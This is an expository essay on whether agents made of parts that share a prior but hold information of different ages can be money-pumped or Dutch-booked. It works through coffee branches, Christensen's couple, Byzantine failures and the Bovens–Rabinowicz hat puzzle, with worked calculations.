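# Can an agent be money-pumped when its parts want the same things but hold information of different ages?

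## Money pumps, Dutch books and three ways for parts to disagree

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that together are certain to leave the agent worse off. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test whether an agent's preferences and beliefs are consistent. The argument is that if a trader can take an agent's money without luck or private knowledge, something is wrong with how the agent values things. The usual example is one person with one set of opinions. Firms, computer networks and teams of software agents are harder to judge because they act through several parts that learn things at different times.

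Suppose a firm has two branches that buy and sell coffee out of one bank account. In the morning, both value a sack at $225. Then a frost warning from Brazil reaches the first branch but not yet the second, and the first now values a sack at $275. A trader buys a sack from the second branch for $225 and sells it to the first for $275. The firm has the same coffee as before and $50 less, whatever the weather does next. Yet both branches want the firm to make money, both held the same view that morning, and each priced the sack correctly given what it knew. It is not obvious that this firm is incoherent in the way a money pump's victim is supposed to be.

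### Preferences, probabilities and expected value

An agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that an agent that holds B and strictly prefers A should be willing to pay something, perhaps very little, to swap. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent wants it. For a firm dealing in modest sums, utility can be measured in dollars.

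Outcomes are rarely certain, so the agent also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an option X weights the utility u of each possible outcome o by its probability p and adds up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

An agent conforms to expected utility theory if it likes X at least as well as Y exactly when EU(X) is at least as large as EU(Y). Replacing utilities with dollars in the EU sum gives an expected value, which is how the coffee prices are calculated. Suppose a sack will sell for $300 if frost strikes and $200 if it does not. A branch that puts the probability of frost at 1/4 values the sack at 1/4 × 300 + 3/4 × 200 = $225. A branch that puts the probability at 3/4 values it at $275.

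The standard way to determine an agent's probabilities is to look at the bets she would accept. In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) describe a bet on a proposition as having a price C and a stake S, which the buyer collects if the proposition is true. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell the bet, it is fair for her, and her probability for the proposition is C/S. For example, someone who values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents has probability 1/2 for heads, so she assigns the bet an expected value of zero at that price.

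An agent's betting prices don't always reflect its beliefs. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek mentions a person who needs $1 for the bus home and will gamble at poor odds to get it. He also mentions agents who see a correlation between a proposition and the placing of a bet on it, so the offer of a bet gives them information about the proposition. This second exception becomes important when an agent has parts.

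### A money pump and a Dutch book

Gustafsson opens with an example of a job candidate, a corrupt dean and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. She starts with A. The dean offers to replace it with C for a $20 bribe, and she pays. She then pays him $20 to trade C for B, and another $20 to trade B for A. She now holds the contract she began with and is $60 poorer. She still prefers C to A, so the dean can start again.

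A candidate who knows all three offers are coming can escape the money pump by reasoning backwards. If she took B, she would then pay to swap it for A, leaving her with A and less money. She would rather keep C, so she accepts the first swap and refuses the second.

Gustafsson replies with a different sequence of offers. The dean first asks for a small payment to leave her with A for good. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if she refuses again, A for C. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. Foreseeing this, she would accept B at the offer before, since she prefers B to C. Her choice at the start is therefore between B and A minus the small payment, and she prefers to pay and keep A. Because she looks ahead, she pays for a contract she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. Gustafsson objects to the cycle in her preferences, since her first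 choice is reasonable given that cycle.

A Dutch book is the counterpart of a money pump for beliefs instead of preferences. It is a set of bets, proposed by a bookmaker, that are each acceptable by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent pays a total of $1.02 for a $1 bet on a statement and a $1 bet on its denial. Suppose the statement is that it will rain tomorrow, and the agent's probabilities are 0.60 for rain and 0.42 for no rain.

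| Agent's result, in cents | If it rains | If it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the bet on rain for 60 | +40 | −60 |
| Buys the bet on no rain for 42 | −42 | +58 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Each bet looks fair at the agent's own price, but the agent loses two cents on the pair whatever the weather. If the probabilities summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy both bets from the agent instead.

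Bruno de Finetti published the general result in 1937. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, state it for any finite collection of events: the stated probabilities are consistent with some probability distribution exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. This means that inconsistent probabilities expose an agent to a Dutch book and that consistent ones protect it. Hájek stresses the second claim, which people tend to forget. Without it, the threat of a Dutch book would be no reason to obey the laws of probability, just as the fact that everyone who breaks those laws eventually dies is no reason to obey them, since everyone who obeys them dies too.

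Andrews and Sarkar use the theorem to measure how incoherent a language model's stated probabilities are. They treat the probabilities as prices and compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return landing in a band just below zero, 0.3833 to a band just above zero, and 0.8167 to the two bands together. The probabilities of the two narrow bands sum to 0.7833, so a bettor who buys a third of a unit on each narrow band and sells a third of a unit on the wide one gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does. Passing this test doesn't prove good judgement, because a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also coherent.

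These arguments have a point even if nobody loses real money. An inconsistent agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker, so many philosophers treat the loss as a symptom of a fault in the agent's valuations. Hájek quotes Brad Armendt, who says the fault is giving the same thing two different valuations at the same time and calls it "divided-mind inconsistency". The coffee firm put two values on the same sack at the same time, but its two branches may not amount to one mind.

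### What the bookmaker may know

Anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent. Suppose an agent will pay 50 cents for a $1 bet on heads and 50 cents for a $1 bet on tails, which are consistent probabilities. A bookmaker who has already seen the coin sells the agent whichever bet is about to lose, so the agent loses 50 cents however the coin landed. This is still not a Dutch book, because each bet would have won if the coin had landed the other way. The agent is sure to lose only because the bookmaker chooses the bet to fit the coin. As Hájek says, a bookmaker who knows the outcomes can take the agent's money in the circumstances that actually hold, but he cannot expose her to losses in all possible circumstances.

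Such a loss shows that the agent is ignorant about the coin, and being more consistent would not fix that. The arguments therefore require that the bookmaker know no more than the agent. Gustafsson asks that the agent know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter use no knowledge the agent lacks. Hájek's typical bookmaker knows the agent's prices but no more about the facts than she does.

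The condition already matters for one person at two dates. *Dutch Book Arguments*, another article in the Stanford Encyclopedia, contains an example from the philosopher Talbott. A woman is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night, and she did. In a year she will have forgotten, and will put the probability at about 10% because she eats spaghetti about one day in ten. Today a bookmaker sells her, for 99 cents, a bet that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night. In a year the bookmaker buys it back for 10 cents, making a certain profit of 89 cents. She has reasoned well at both dates. Christopher Hitchcock argues that a bookmaker in such a case may need information that the woman doesn't have.

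Hitchcock's test does not settle every case. David Christensen imagines a man who has taken a drug that will convince him, within the hour, that he can fly. The drug leaves his memory alone, so a bookmaker needs no private information to profit from trading with him before and after it takes effect, yet the man is surely right to disregard now what he will believe then. The test may also miss inconsistencies. A person who doubts a difficult theorem may lose only to someone who knows the proof, but on one view her probabilities are inconsistent no matter who knows it. The test is best kept for matters of fact, such as frosts and coin tosses, and even there passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a Dutch book to be evidence of irrationality.

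A bookmaker can also benefit from information he doesn't have. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Suppose she gives heads probability 1/2 throughout. On Sunday the bookmaker makes an even bet with her for $15, which she wins on tails. At every waking he makes an even bet with her for $10, which she wins on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. She loses $5 either way, even though the bookmaker sleeps and wakes along with her and never knows more than she does.

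Hitchcock counts this against the answer 1/2. *Dutch Book Arguments* replies that the experiment itself triggers the bets, so the loss does not come from Beauty's beliefs alone. This reply seems right, and it carries over to agents with parts. When events determine which part receives an offer, or how many offers are made, the offers can depend on the facts even if the bookmaker knows none of them.

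### Why parts disagree

Here, an agent is composite if it consists of several parts that can each act for the whole, and whose gains and losses go into one account. A part is anything that decides separately, such as a person in a group, a server, a copy of a model, or one agent at one time. The idea follows Bovens and Rabinowicz, who describe a group with common assets that each member can draw on alone. The members of their group also have common interests, but a composite agent's parts need not.

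The coffee trader's profit is a puzzle only because the branches share an account and can act separately. If they had belonged to rival firms, no single agent would have been certain to lose the $50. There would have been only one price if a head office with all the news had approved every trade.

Parts can put different prices on the same thing because they want different things. A committee whose members each have consistent preferences can then vote its way into the same cycle of preferences that ruined the dean's candidate. More information may not help, because the members may already agree on every fact.

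Parts can also want the same thing but start from different priors, the probability distributions they hold before the evidence comes in. Two such parts can read the same reports and still disagree. A bookmaker can profit from a couple who disagree in this way if they share a bank account. Bovens and Rabinowicz observe that something epistemic seems to be amiss in the story of such a couple, perhaps because one of them is unduly optimistic or because they started from different priors.

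The coffee branches had no such quarrel. They had a common prior, one probability distribution from which all the parts start, so that their beliefs differ only through what each has learned. Let the shared probability of frost be 1/4, and suppose that warnings precede 90% of frosts but also come 10% of the time when no frost follows. The standard rule for learning, conditionalization, replaces the old probability of frost with its probability given the warning:

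P(frost | warning) = (1/4 × 0.9) / (1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.1) = 0.225 / 0.3 = 3/4

The first branch has made this calculation, and the second would do the same and reach the same price if it had the message. The $50 gap therefore lasts until the message arrives.

A part is stale when it acts on information that has since changed or that another part has already improved on. Staleness is a special case of different information under a common prior. Two branches that each read a different report at noon would also know different things, but neither would be stale relative to the other.

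Staleness also differs from simple inconsistency, though the two can look similar from outside. In Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment, separate sessions of a model answered questions about the same stock using the same 60 days of returns, and their answers were still inconsistent with one another. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent of 15 models and about 20 cents for the least coherent. One message would have prevented the coffee firm's loss, but fresher data would not have prevented the losses in this experiment.

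The coffee trader needed only two price lists and may never have heard of the frost. Hájek's bookmaker is allowed to know the agent's prices, so by that standard the trader had no unfair advantage. Yet neither branch knew both prices, and anyone who sees $225 and $275 side by side can guess that one branch has heard something. If "the agent" means the firm, with everything its branches know between them, the trader knew nothing that the agent did not, and the $50 looks like the proceeds of a Dutch book. If it means an individual branch, each one simply traded with someone better informed.

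## A couple with different opinions and one bank account

A husband thinks the probability that tomorrow will be dry is 0.7, and his wife thinks it is 0.5. They keep their money in one bank account, and each can bet with it without asking the other. A bookmaker sells the husband a bet for $70 that pays $100 if the day is dry, then buys an identical bet from the wife for $50. Each spouse considers their own price fair.

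| Couple's result, in dollars | Dry day | Wet day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Husband buys the bet for 70 | +30 | −70 |
| Wife sells the bet for 50 | −50 | +50 |
| Total | −20 | −20 |

The case comes from *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen, 1991), though the figures of 0.7 and 0.5 are only illustrative. Philosophers call it a Double Agent Dutch Book. If the spouses compared their trades afterwards, they would agree that the two trades together cost them $20, but disagree about whose trade was the mistake. The husband would think his wife sold something worth $70 for $50, while she would think he paid $70 for something worth $50.

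Ryder (1981) had made the point about groups ten years earlier, in *Consequences of a simple extension of the Dutch Book argument*. Pettigrew (2022), in the essays *Should we agree?*, credits Ryder and Donald Gillies with the general result. If two members of a group give different probabilities to the same proposition, there is a bet each should accept, and the two bets together are certain to lose the group money. Pettigrew does not find this surprising. One person who somehow gave a dry day probabilities of both 0.7 and 0.5 would lose $20 on the same two trades, and the arithmetic is the same when the probabilities belong to two people.

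The members can be made to lose money even if their opinions are about different propositions. In another of Pettigrew's examples, one person gives probability 0.6 to rain and another gives 0.8 to rain with wind. No single probability distribution can include both numbers, because rain with wind cannot be more likely than rain. A bookmaker can buy a bet from the first person for $60 that pays $100 if it rains, and sell the second person a bet for $80 that pays $100 if it rains with wind. Together, the pair loses $20 if it stays dry or rains with wind, and $120 if it rains without wind.

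### One person at two times

Christensen used the couple to question an argument about how individuals should change their minds. Philosophers have defended rules for doing so with Dutch strategies, which are Dutch books whose bets come at different times. The main rule is conditionalization, which the coffee firm's first branch followed when it raised its probability of frost after the warning.

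The argument for conditionalization comes from David Lewis and Paul Teller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an agent who gives probability 1/5 to a statement S, 1/5 to a statement T, and 1/10 to both being true. Her probability for S given T is therefore 1/2. Suppose S says that her train will be late tomorrow, and T says that it will snow tonight. In the morning she will learn whether it has snowed, and if it has, conditionalization requires her to raise her probability of a late train to 1/2. Suppose she would raise it only to 3/10, and that a bookmaker knows this.

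Tonight she buys two bets, both fair by her present probabilities. One costs $50 and pays $100 if the train is late, but the bookmaker refunds the price if it doesn't snow. The other costs $2 and pays $10 if it snows. If it does snow, in the morning she sells the bookmaker a bet that pays $100 if the train is late. The price is $30, which she then considers fair.

| Her result, in dollars | Snow, train late | Snow, train on time | No snow |
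| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on a late train, refunded without snow | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Bet on snow | +8 | +8 | −2 |
| Bet on a late train, sold in the morning | −70 | +30 | no trade |
| Total | −12 | −12 | −2 |

If she had followed conditionalization, she would have asked for $50 in the morning and the scheme would have failed. If she had planned to raise her probability above 1/2, the bookmaker could have reversed the bets. He needs to know in advance only how she would respond to snow, not whether it will snow.

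Bas van Fraassen used Dutch strategies to defend a further principle, which he called Reflection, in 1984. It connects a person's probability now for a proposition A with the probability she will have later:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

If she supposes that she will later give A probability r, then on that supposition she should give it probability r now. Her probability today must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The coffee branches met this condition on the morning before the news. They gave probability 0.3 to a warning, which would raise their probability of frost to 3/4, and 0.7 to no warning, which would lower it to 1/28. The weighted average is 1/4, which was their probability that morning.

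Christensen objects to Reflection because a person may have good reason to expect that she will think badly later. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, recounts his most serious example. A woman thinks there is a small chance that a drug will make her 95% confident that she has no probability above 0.90. Her 95% confidence would itself make that claim false. She can't follow both Reflection and the laws of probability, because the probability she gives the claim today, supposing the drug has this effect, should then be zero, but Reflection requires it to be 0.95.

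W. J. Talbott showed that ordinary forgetting raises the same problem as strange drugs. His example is a woman who is 99% sure today that she had spaghetti for dinner but will have forgotten it in a year. Her probability will fall although she has learned nothing that counts against spaghetti, which violates conditionalization. Her later self will know less than her earlier self, but a diary entry could supply the missing information. Talbott argued that rationality cannot require what people cannot do, and he gave up both conditionalization and Reflection as strict requirements. In his view, a guaranteed loss counts against an agent's rationality only if she is aware of it. Miller replies that Dutch books could not then reveal inconsistencies that people haven't noticed.

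The couple's case led Christensen to doubt Dutch strategy arguments. The husband and wife are sure to lose $20, but neither has to be irrational, because reasonable people may start from different priors. Replacing the wife with the husband's later self turns their case into a Dutch strategy. If the loss doesn't show that either spouse is irrational, it is hard to see why the same loss should show that one person is irrational for having different opinions at different times. Christensen still treats an ordinary Dutch book, with all its bets at one time, as a test of rationality. He also accepts conditionalization, but his argument leaves him without the best-known defence of it.

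### Whether a person is more of a unit than a couple

One reply is that a person's earlier and later selves belong together in a way that two people do not. The later self has to live with the earlier self's bets, and the earlier self can prepare for this by leaving a note or refusing to bet. Miller makes a related point against the idea that a Dutch book tests only a person's state at one moment. He argues that agents, not momentary states, have preferences and receive payoffs. On this view, we should judge the person who lasts through the whole series of bets.

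This is a good reason to hold people to some standard over time. It doesn't show that every sure loss violates the standard, since the spaghetti eater is one person and still can't remember every dinner. The difference between her and the couple is also smaller than it may seem, because the spouses share at least the financial results of each other's bets and could have talked before placing them.

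Pettigrew examines the couple more closely and asks when a group can itself be irrational. Following Kenny Easwaran's account of cities, he answers that a group is irrational if it doesn't use the best available means to its ends. Gillies had limited his argument to groups whose members share a purpose and have good lines of communication. On Pettigrew's account, communication matters because we can't fault a group for failing to agree if it had no way of agreeing. If it could set up a line of communication for less than the disagreement costs, it has a reason to do so. By this standard, Christensen can be right about each spouse while the couple is still at fault, because a short conversation would have saved them $20.

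Pettigrew also doubts that a possible sure loss is enough to show that a person or a group is irrational. In his second essay, he points out that the bookmaker's bets are only one series of decisions the couple might face, and their opinions might serve them well in others. He proposes averaging over all the decisions that an opinion might guide, weighted by how likely each one is. Under some natural assumptions, this average works like a score for accuracy under which anyone who holds a probability expects it to do better than any alternative. Squared error is a simple score of this kind. On a dry day, the husband is off by 0.3 and the wife by 0.5, so their squared errors add up to 0.34. If both had said 0.6, the total would have been 0.32. On a wet day, the totals are 0.74 for their actual opinions and 0.72 for the compromise. The couple does better with a shared 0.6 whatever the weather,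 although on a dry day the husband's own score would have been better with his 0.7.

This is a stronger argument for agreement than the $20 loss, since it doesn't depend on meeting a clever bookmaker. But it still applies only if the couple can agree before they act.

### Disagreement as a computer fault

Miller rejects Christensen's distinction between ordinary Dutch books and the other two cases, Dutch strategies and disagreements between equals. He argues that all three come from what computer scientists call Byzantine failures. The name comes from a problem that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. Several generals surround a city and must decide whether to attack or retreat. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, but some generals may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. If there are t traitors and nobody can detect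 a forged message, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3t + 1 generals.

The same problem arises in computers without any treachery. A broken processor may report one value to one neighbour and a different value to another. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, one that presents "different symptoms to different observers". If the fault prevents a system from reaching an agreement it needs, this is called a Byzantine failure. A system can avoid the failure by detecting and correcting the fault, for instance with enough extra processors.

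Miller applies this to two friends who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals because one of them has skipped a line or forgotten to carry a digit without noticing. The two friends can't settle the total by majority vote, whereas a group of four generals can cope with one traitor. He treats Christensen's couple the same way. The husband sees his wife's pessimism as a fault in how she forms opinions, but she has no reason to accept him as the judge of that.

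The two selves in a Dutch strategy are likewise two processors that disagree, and two are too few to determine which is right. An ordinary Dutch book can also result from an uncorrected fault, since someone who assigns probability 0.60 to rain and 0.42 to no rain may have made an arithmetic mistake she didn't catch. Because uncorrected faults produce all three kinds of loss, Miller sees no principled reason to count only one kind of loss against an agent's rationality.

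Miller also has an answer to Talbott. The spaghetti eater can forget the meal as long as she stores the number 0.99 and doesn't change it until she gets new evidence. An ideal agent has a probability for every proposition, so it must have enough memory to store them. Miller accepts that humans will inevitably fail this standard and doesn't offer it as a rule for them. He advises them to refuse some bets, for example when they visit a bookmaker with a partner who shares their bank account but has different opinions.

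The account explains the restaurant bill well but is less convincing about the couple. Miller counts almost any change of opinion that doesn't follow conditionalization as a fault, but the wife may have followed conditionalization perfectly from a different prior. To find a fault in the couple, he has to assume that only one prior is correct. He accepts this, and suggests that ideal agents would all get the same prior from a principle of indifference, which treats possibilities alike when no evidence distinguishes them. Christensen can reject the assumption. If reasonable priors can differ, the couple can lose $20 without either spouse being at fault.

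Miller also objects that splitting the difference assumes both people are wrong by amounts that exactly cancel. That is a fair objection for the restaurant bill, but for the weather, the squared errors show that a compromise can help the couple even if one spouse judged the evidence perfectly.

### A late forecast

Suppose the wife isn't a pessimist. Both spouses began the evening at 0.5, and then only the husband heard a better forecast. It raised his probability to 0.7, and it would have done the same to hers. The bookmaker makes the same two trades, and the couple loses the same $20.

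It is hard to call this a Byzantine fault. Miller adopts a definition on which the fault is permanent, undetectable by the system itself, and arbitrary, meaning that nobody could predict the result from knowing the procedure. The wife's price isn't arbitrary, because anyone who knows her prior and what she has heard can work it out, and she would quote everybody the same price. She may also know that she has missed the forecast, so the fault may be detectable. Miller sets aside the question of timing because the bets in a Dutch strategy come in turns, and he counts a fault as permanent if it lasts until the end of the turn. If the forecast arrives after the bets, the fault is permanent in this sense, but the wife's price still isn't arbitrary.

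At the end of his paper, Miller considers agents who differ only in their evidence, and claims that fault-free agents with the same priors can't fall victim to a Double Agent Dutch Book. The claim needs a proof, but he doesn't give one.

In Pettigrew's third essay, Ada and Baz have the same prior for two independent tosses of a fair coin. Ada will see the first toss, Baz will see the second, and they can't communicate afterwards. Suppose they share a purse, and a bookmaker then asks each of them for a fair price on a bet that pays $100 if the first toss landed heads. Baz always says $50. Ada says $100 if it landed heads and $0 if it landed tails. The bookmaker buys the bet from whoever quotes less and sells it to whoever quotes more, so the purse loses $50 either way.

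Neither Ada nor Baz has made a mistake. The bookmaker hasn't seen any of the tosses, but he worked out the result of the first from Ada's price. Miller keeps the usual condition that the bookmaker must know no more than the bettor. That rules out this scheme if the bettor is Baz, but not if the bettor is the pair, because Ada already knew the result. The claim might hold for a bookmaker who has to choose his trades before he hears any prices. A proof would have to specify what the bookmaker may see and when he may choose his trades.

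Ada and Baz could stay in agreement by ignoring what they see, but Pettigrew shows that this would be a worse plan. Their squared errors always add up to 1 if both stick to 1/2 for both tosses, and to 1/2 if each learns from the toss they see. They do best to start from the same prior and update on their own evidence, even though this lets the bookmaker profit from them.

Christensen's original example of the couple can't show how much of this is due to staleness. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 might come from different priors, a mistake in reasoning, or a forecast that only one spouse has heard, and the bookmaker makes $20 in each case. To isolate the effect of information, we need a group whose members have the same prior, reason correctly, and know this about one another. Bovens and Rabinowicz use such a group in their hat puzzle.

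## Three people, three hats and one purse

Bovens and Rabinowicz asked whether a bookmaker could take money from a group in which nobody has made a mistake. In their Story of the Hats, Alice, Barbara and Carol keep their money in a common purse. Each can bet from it without asking the others, and each cares only about how much it holds. In the dark, each woman puts on a hat, and a separate toss of a fair coin determines whether it is black or white. When the lights come on, each sees the other two hats but not her own. The women share a prior and trust one another's reasoning.

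The bets are on whether the hats are mixed, meaning not all the same colour. Six of the eight equally likely combinations are mixed, so in the dark all three women give this probability 3/4. When the lights come on, each woman will see the other two hats. If she sees one black and one white, she will be certain that the hats are mixed. If she sees two of the same colour, the answer depends on her own hat, so her probability will be 1/2. Only the woman with the odd hat will see a matching pair if the hats are mixed, and all three women will if they are not. At least one woman will therefore have probability 1/2 however the coins land.

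Before the lights come on, the bookmaker sells the group a bet for $3 that pays $4 if the hats are mixed. All three women consider this a fair price. Once the lights are on, he offers to buy one identical bet for $2, which is a fair price for anyone who thinks the probability of mixed hats is 1/2. If several women volunteer to sell, he picks one at random.

| Group's result, in dollars | Hats mixed | Hats all the same |
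| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the first bet for 3 | +1 | −3 |
| Sells the second bet for 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

The group seems certain to lose $1. The bookmaker hasn't seen any of the hats, and the women know from the start which two offers he will make. Christensen's husband and wife could each blame the loss on the other's opinion, but these women have no such dispute. If the hats all match, the women never even disagree, because their probabilities fall from 3/4 to 1/2 together.

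In a footnote, Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a version in which both bets happen at once. They add a fourth woman, Diana, who has no hat and can't see the others. Her probability stays at 3/4, so the bookmaker can sell her the $3 bet while he buys the $2 bet from one of the other women. Diana is stale relative to each of them, since she knows only what everyone knew in the dark. Alice, Barbara and Carol are not stale relative to one another, because each can see the others' hats but not her own.

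### How the Dutch book came and went

In 1998 the mathematician Todd Ebert posed a puzzle in which players try to guess the colours of their own hats. Bovens sent Rabinowicz a newspaper article about it in 2001. Rabinowicz replied that a variant might produce a Dutch book against a group of rational people.

Bovens (2006), in *Four Brides for Twelve Brothers*, claimed that it did, and told the story as a fable. A poor mother in Thracia has four daughters and no money for their dowries. Three brothers with a shared family fortune propose to each daughter, hoping that she will marry all of them. Three of the daughters will accept and one will refuse, so each set of brothers puts the chance of a wedding at 3/4. A daughter who will accept first sends "yes" to two of the brothers and "maybe" to the third. The daughter who will refuse sends "maybe" to all three. For a brother who receives a "maybe",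 the probability of a wedding is therefore:

P(wedding | maybe) = (3/4 × 1/3) / (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1) = 1/2

The mother sells each family a bet on the wedding for three coins and buys it back for two from the first brother to reach her door. She makes one coin from each family, enough to pay for all four dowries.

Bovens's Thracians accept every bet that is fair or better by their own probabilities, and no others. If people follow this rule, the mother does make her four coins, but it was a mistake to assume that fully rational people would follow it. Bovens and Rabinowicz withdrew the claim in *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (2009) and argued that nobody should offer to sell the second bet. They acknowledge in *The Puzzle of the Hats* (2010) that Anthony Williams was the first to suspect this.

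### Why Alice should not volunteer

Suppose Alice sees two black hats. Her probability that the hats are mixed is 1/2, so $2 looks like a fair price for the second bet. But she also has to consider what Barbara and Carol can see.

If the hats are mixed, then Alice's own hat is white and the other two women each see one black hat and one white hat. They know that the bookmaker would win the bet, so neither will sell it to him. If Alice volunteers, she will be the only one, and the group will lose $2 on the sale.

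If all the hats are black, Barbara and Carol are in the same position as Alice. Suppose they volunteer, as the Dutch book assumes. The bookmaker will then buy the bet from somebody and the group will gain $2, whether or not Alice volunteers too. Her offer therefore matters only when the hats are mixed, and selling is a mistake in that case.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also put this in terms of probabilities. If every woman who sees matching hats volunteers, Alice is certain to be the seller when the hats are mixed but has only a 1/3 chance when they all match. Once she takes into account that the bookmaker has accepted her offer, her probability that the hats are mixed is:

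P(mixed | Alice sells) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

At that probability, a fair price is the $3 the group paid for the first bet, so the bookmaker would make nothing by buying it back at that price. He profits at $2 because of selection, meaning that whether Alice's offer goes through depends on what Barbara and Carol know.

In 2009, Bovens and Rabinowicz compared this to asking a friend to drive into town in the morning and place a bet that it will snow at noon. You may think snow is as likely as not, and the odds may match your estimate. But your friend's car often won't start after a cold night, so your friend will mostly place the bet on days when you will lose it.

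They conclude that the odds at which Alice should bet differ from her probability. In *The puzzle of the hats*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that they misdescribe the offer, because the bet takes effect only if the bookmaker picks Alice. With both of the other women ready to volunteer on seeing matching hats, there is a 1/2 chance that she sells and loses $2, and a 1/6 chance that she sells and gains $2. The offer is worth 1/2 × (−2) + 1/6 × 2 = −2/3 of a dollar to her, so she should refuse it on her ordinary probability alone.

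Schwarz's description is simpler, and both sides agree that she should refuse, and for the same reason. But his figure measures the average result of Alice's own trades, while she cares about the purse. When the hats all match, the purse gains $2 even if she doesn't volunteer. Volunteering adds nothing in that case and costs the purse $2 when the hats are mixed, so on average it costs the purse $1.

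### What all three should do

Alice was willing to stay back because Barbara and Carol would sell the bet if all the hats matched. But Barbara and Carol could reason the same way, and then nobody would sell it. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore use game theory to find out what all three should do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own.

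The bookmaker needs every woman who sees matching hats to volunteer, but this is not an equilibrium. When Alice sees matching hats, the second bet has an expected value of zero for the group if she volunteers. If she alone stays back, the group gains $2 when all three hats match and loses nothing when they are mixed, for an expected value of $1. Staying back is also better if each of the others volunteers with any probability p above zero on seeing matching hats. The group can then expect p(2 − p) dollars if Alice stays back and nothing if she volunteers.

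If all three women volunteer no matter which hats they see, they are in equilibrium. No one can prevent the sale on her own, so no one has a reason to change her strategy, and the bookmaker makes his dollar. But a woman who sees two different hats is then volunteering for a bet she knows the group will lose. If the other two accidentally failed to volunteer, her offer would cost the purse $2. The equilibrium therefore fails the economist Reinhard Selten's stricter test of trembling-hand perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive a small chance that players make mistakes.

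| Strategies | Nash equilibrium? | Survives slips? | How often the second bet is sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each woman volunteers if she sees matching hats | No | No | Always |
| Each woman volunteers whatever she sees | Yes | No | Always |
| Nobody volunteers | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Only Alice volunteers, and only if she sees matching hats | Yes | Yes | Half the time |

In their 2010 analysis, Bovens and Rabinowicz looked for an equilibrium in which all the players do the same thing, and considered only what they should do on seeing matching hats. They later found this unsatisfactory, and credited Chlump Chatkupt with helping them see why. Their 2011 paper lets strategies depend on everything a woman might see. It shows that an equilibrium doesn't survive slips if every woman in it is sure to volunteer on seeing matching hats. The bookmaker therefore can't count on finding a seller,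 even though the women's beliefs haven't changed.

### Limiting the number of sellers

The bookmaker's profit depends on his buying only one bet after the lights come on. Bovens and Rabinowicz don't work out the case where he must buy from every willing woman, but it can be calculated from their figures. If the hats were mixed, the group would gain $1 on the first bet and lose $2 on a single sale, for a total loss of $1. If the hats all matched, it would lose $3 on the first bet and gain $2 on each of three sales, for a total gain of $3. The group's expected gain is 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 3 = 0, so there is no Dutch book. Schwarz considers a bookmaker who must also sell the first bet to all three women. The group then gains $1 if the hats are mixed and loses $3 if they match, which again averages to zero.

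The women could also protect themselves by limiting who may sell. This would be a joint policy, a rule fixed in advance that tells every part what to do for each thing it might know, judged by the result for the whole. Suppose they name k women who will volunteer if they see matching hats, while the others always stay back. This calculation is not in the papers either, but it uses the same method as their 2010 analysis. The hats are mixed with probability 3/4, and the woman who then sees a matching pair is one of the k sellers with probability k/3. If the hats all match, which has probability 1/4, a sale is certain as long as there is at least one seller. The expected value of the second bet, as judged in the dark, is therefore:

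3/4 × k/3 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = (1 − k)/2, for k of at least 1

If k is 0, there is no sale and the value is zero. With three sellers, the value is −$1, which is the loss in the Dutch book. With one seller, the value is zero because, over both bets, the group gains $1 half the time and loses $1 half the time.

In 2010, Bovens and Rabinowicz also considered what would happen if the bookmaker raised his second price from $2 to $8/3, or about $2.67. He would still make a guaranteed profit of a third of a dollar if he could always find a seller. At this price, the same calculation gives a value of (2 − k)/3, again for k of at least 1.

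| Women who sell if they see matching hats | Expected value at $2 | Expected value at $2.67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | +$0.33 |
| Two | −$0.50 | 0 |
| Three | −$1.00 | −$0.33 |

At the higher price, refusing every offer is no longer the best policy. The women would do better to name one seller, but they would have to talk before the lights come on. If they can't talk and all follow the same rule, their best policy is for each to volunteer with probability 0.29 when she sees matching hats. This is worth about 14 cents to the group, but it doesn't guarantee the bookmaker a sale.

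The women's probabilities are the same under all of these policies. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, follow Gillies in expecting coherence from groups that share a goal and can coordinate. If limits on sharing information make full coherence impossible, they think the group should get as close as it can. The women share a goal, but they can avoid the sure loss without bringing their probabilities closer together. One woman can be certain that the hats are mixed while another gives that a probability of 1/2, and the purse is safe as long as they don't all sell on those probabilities.

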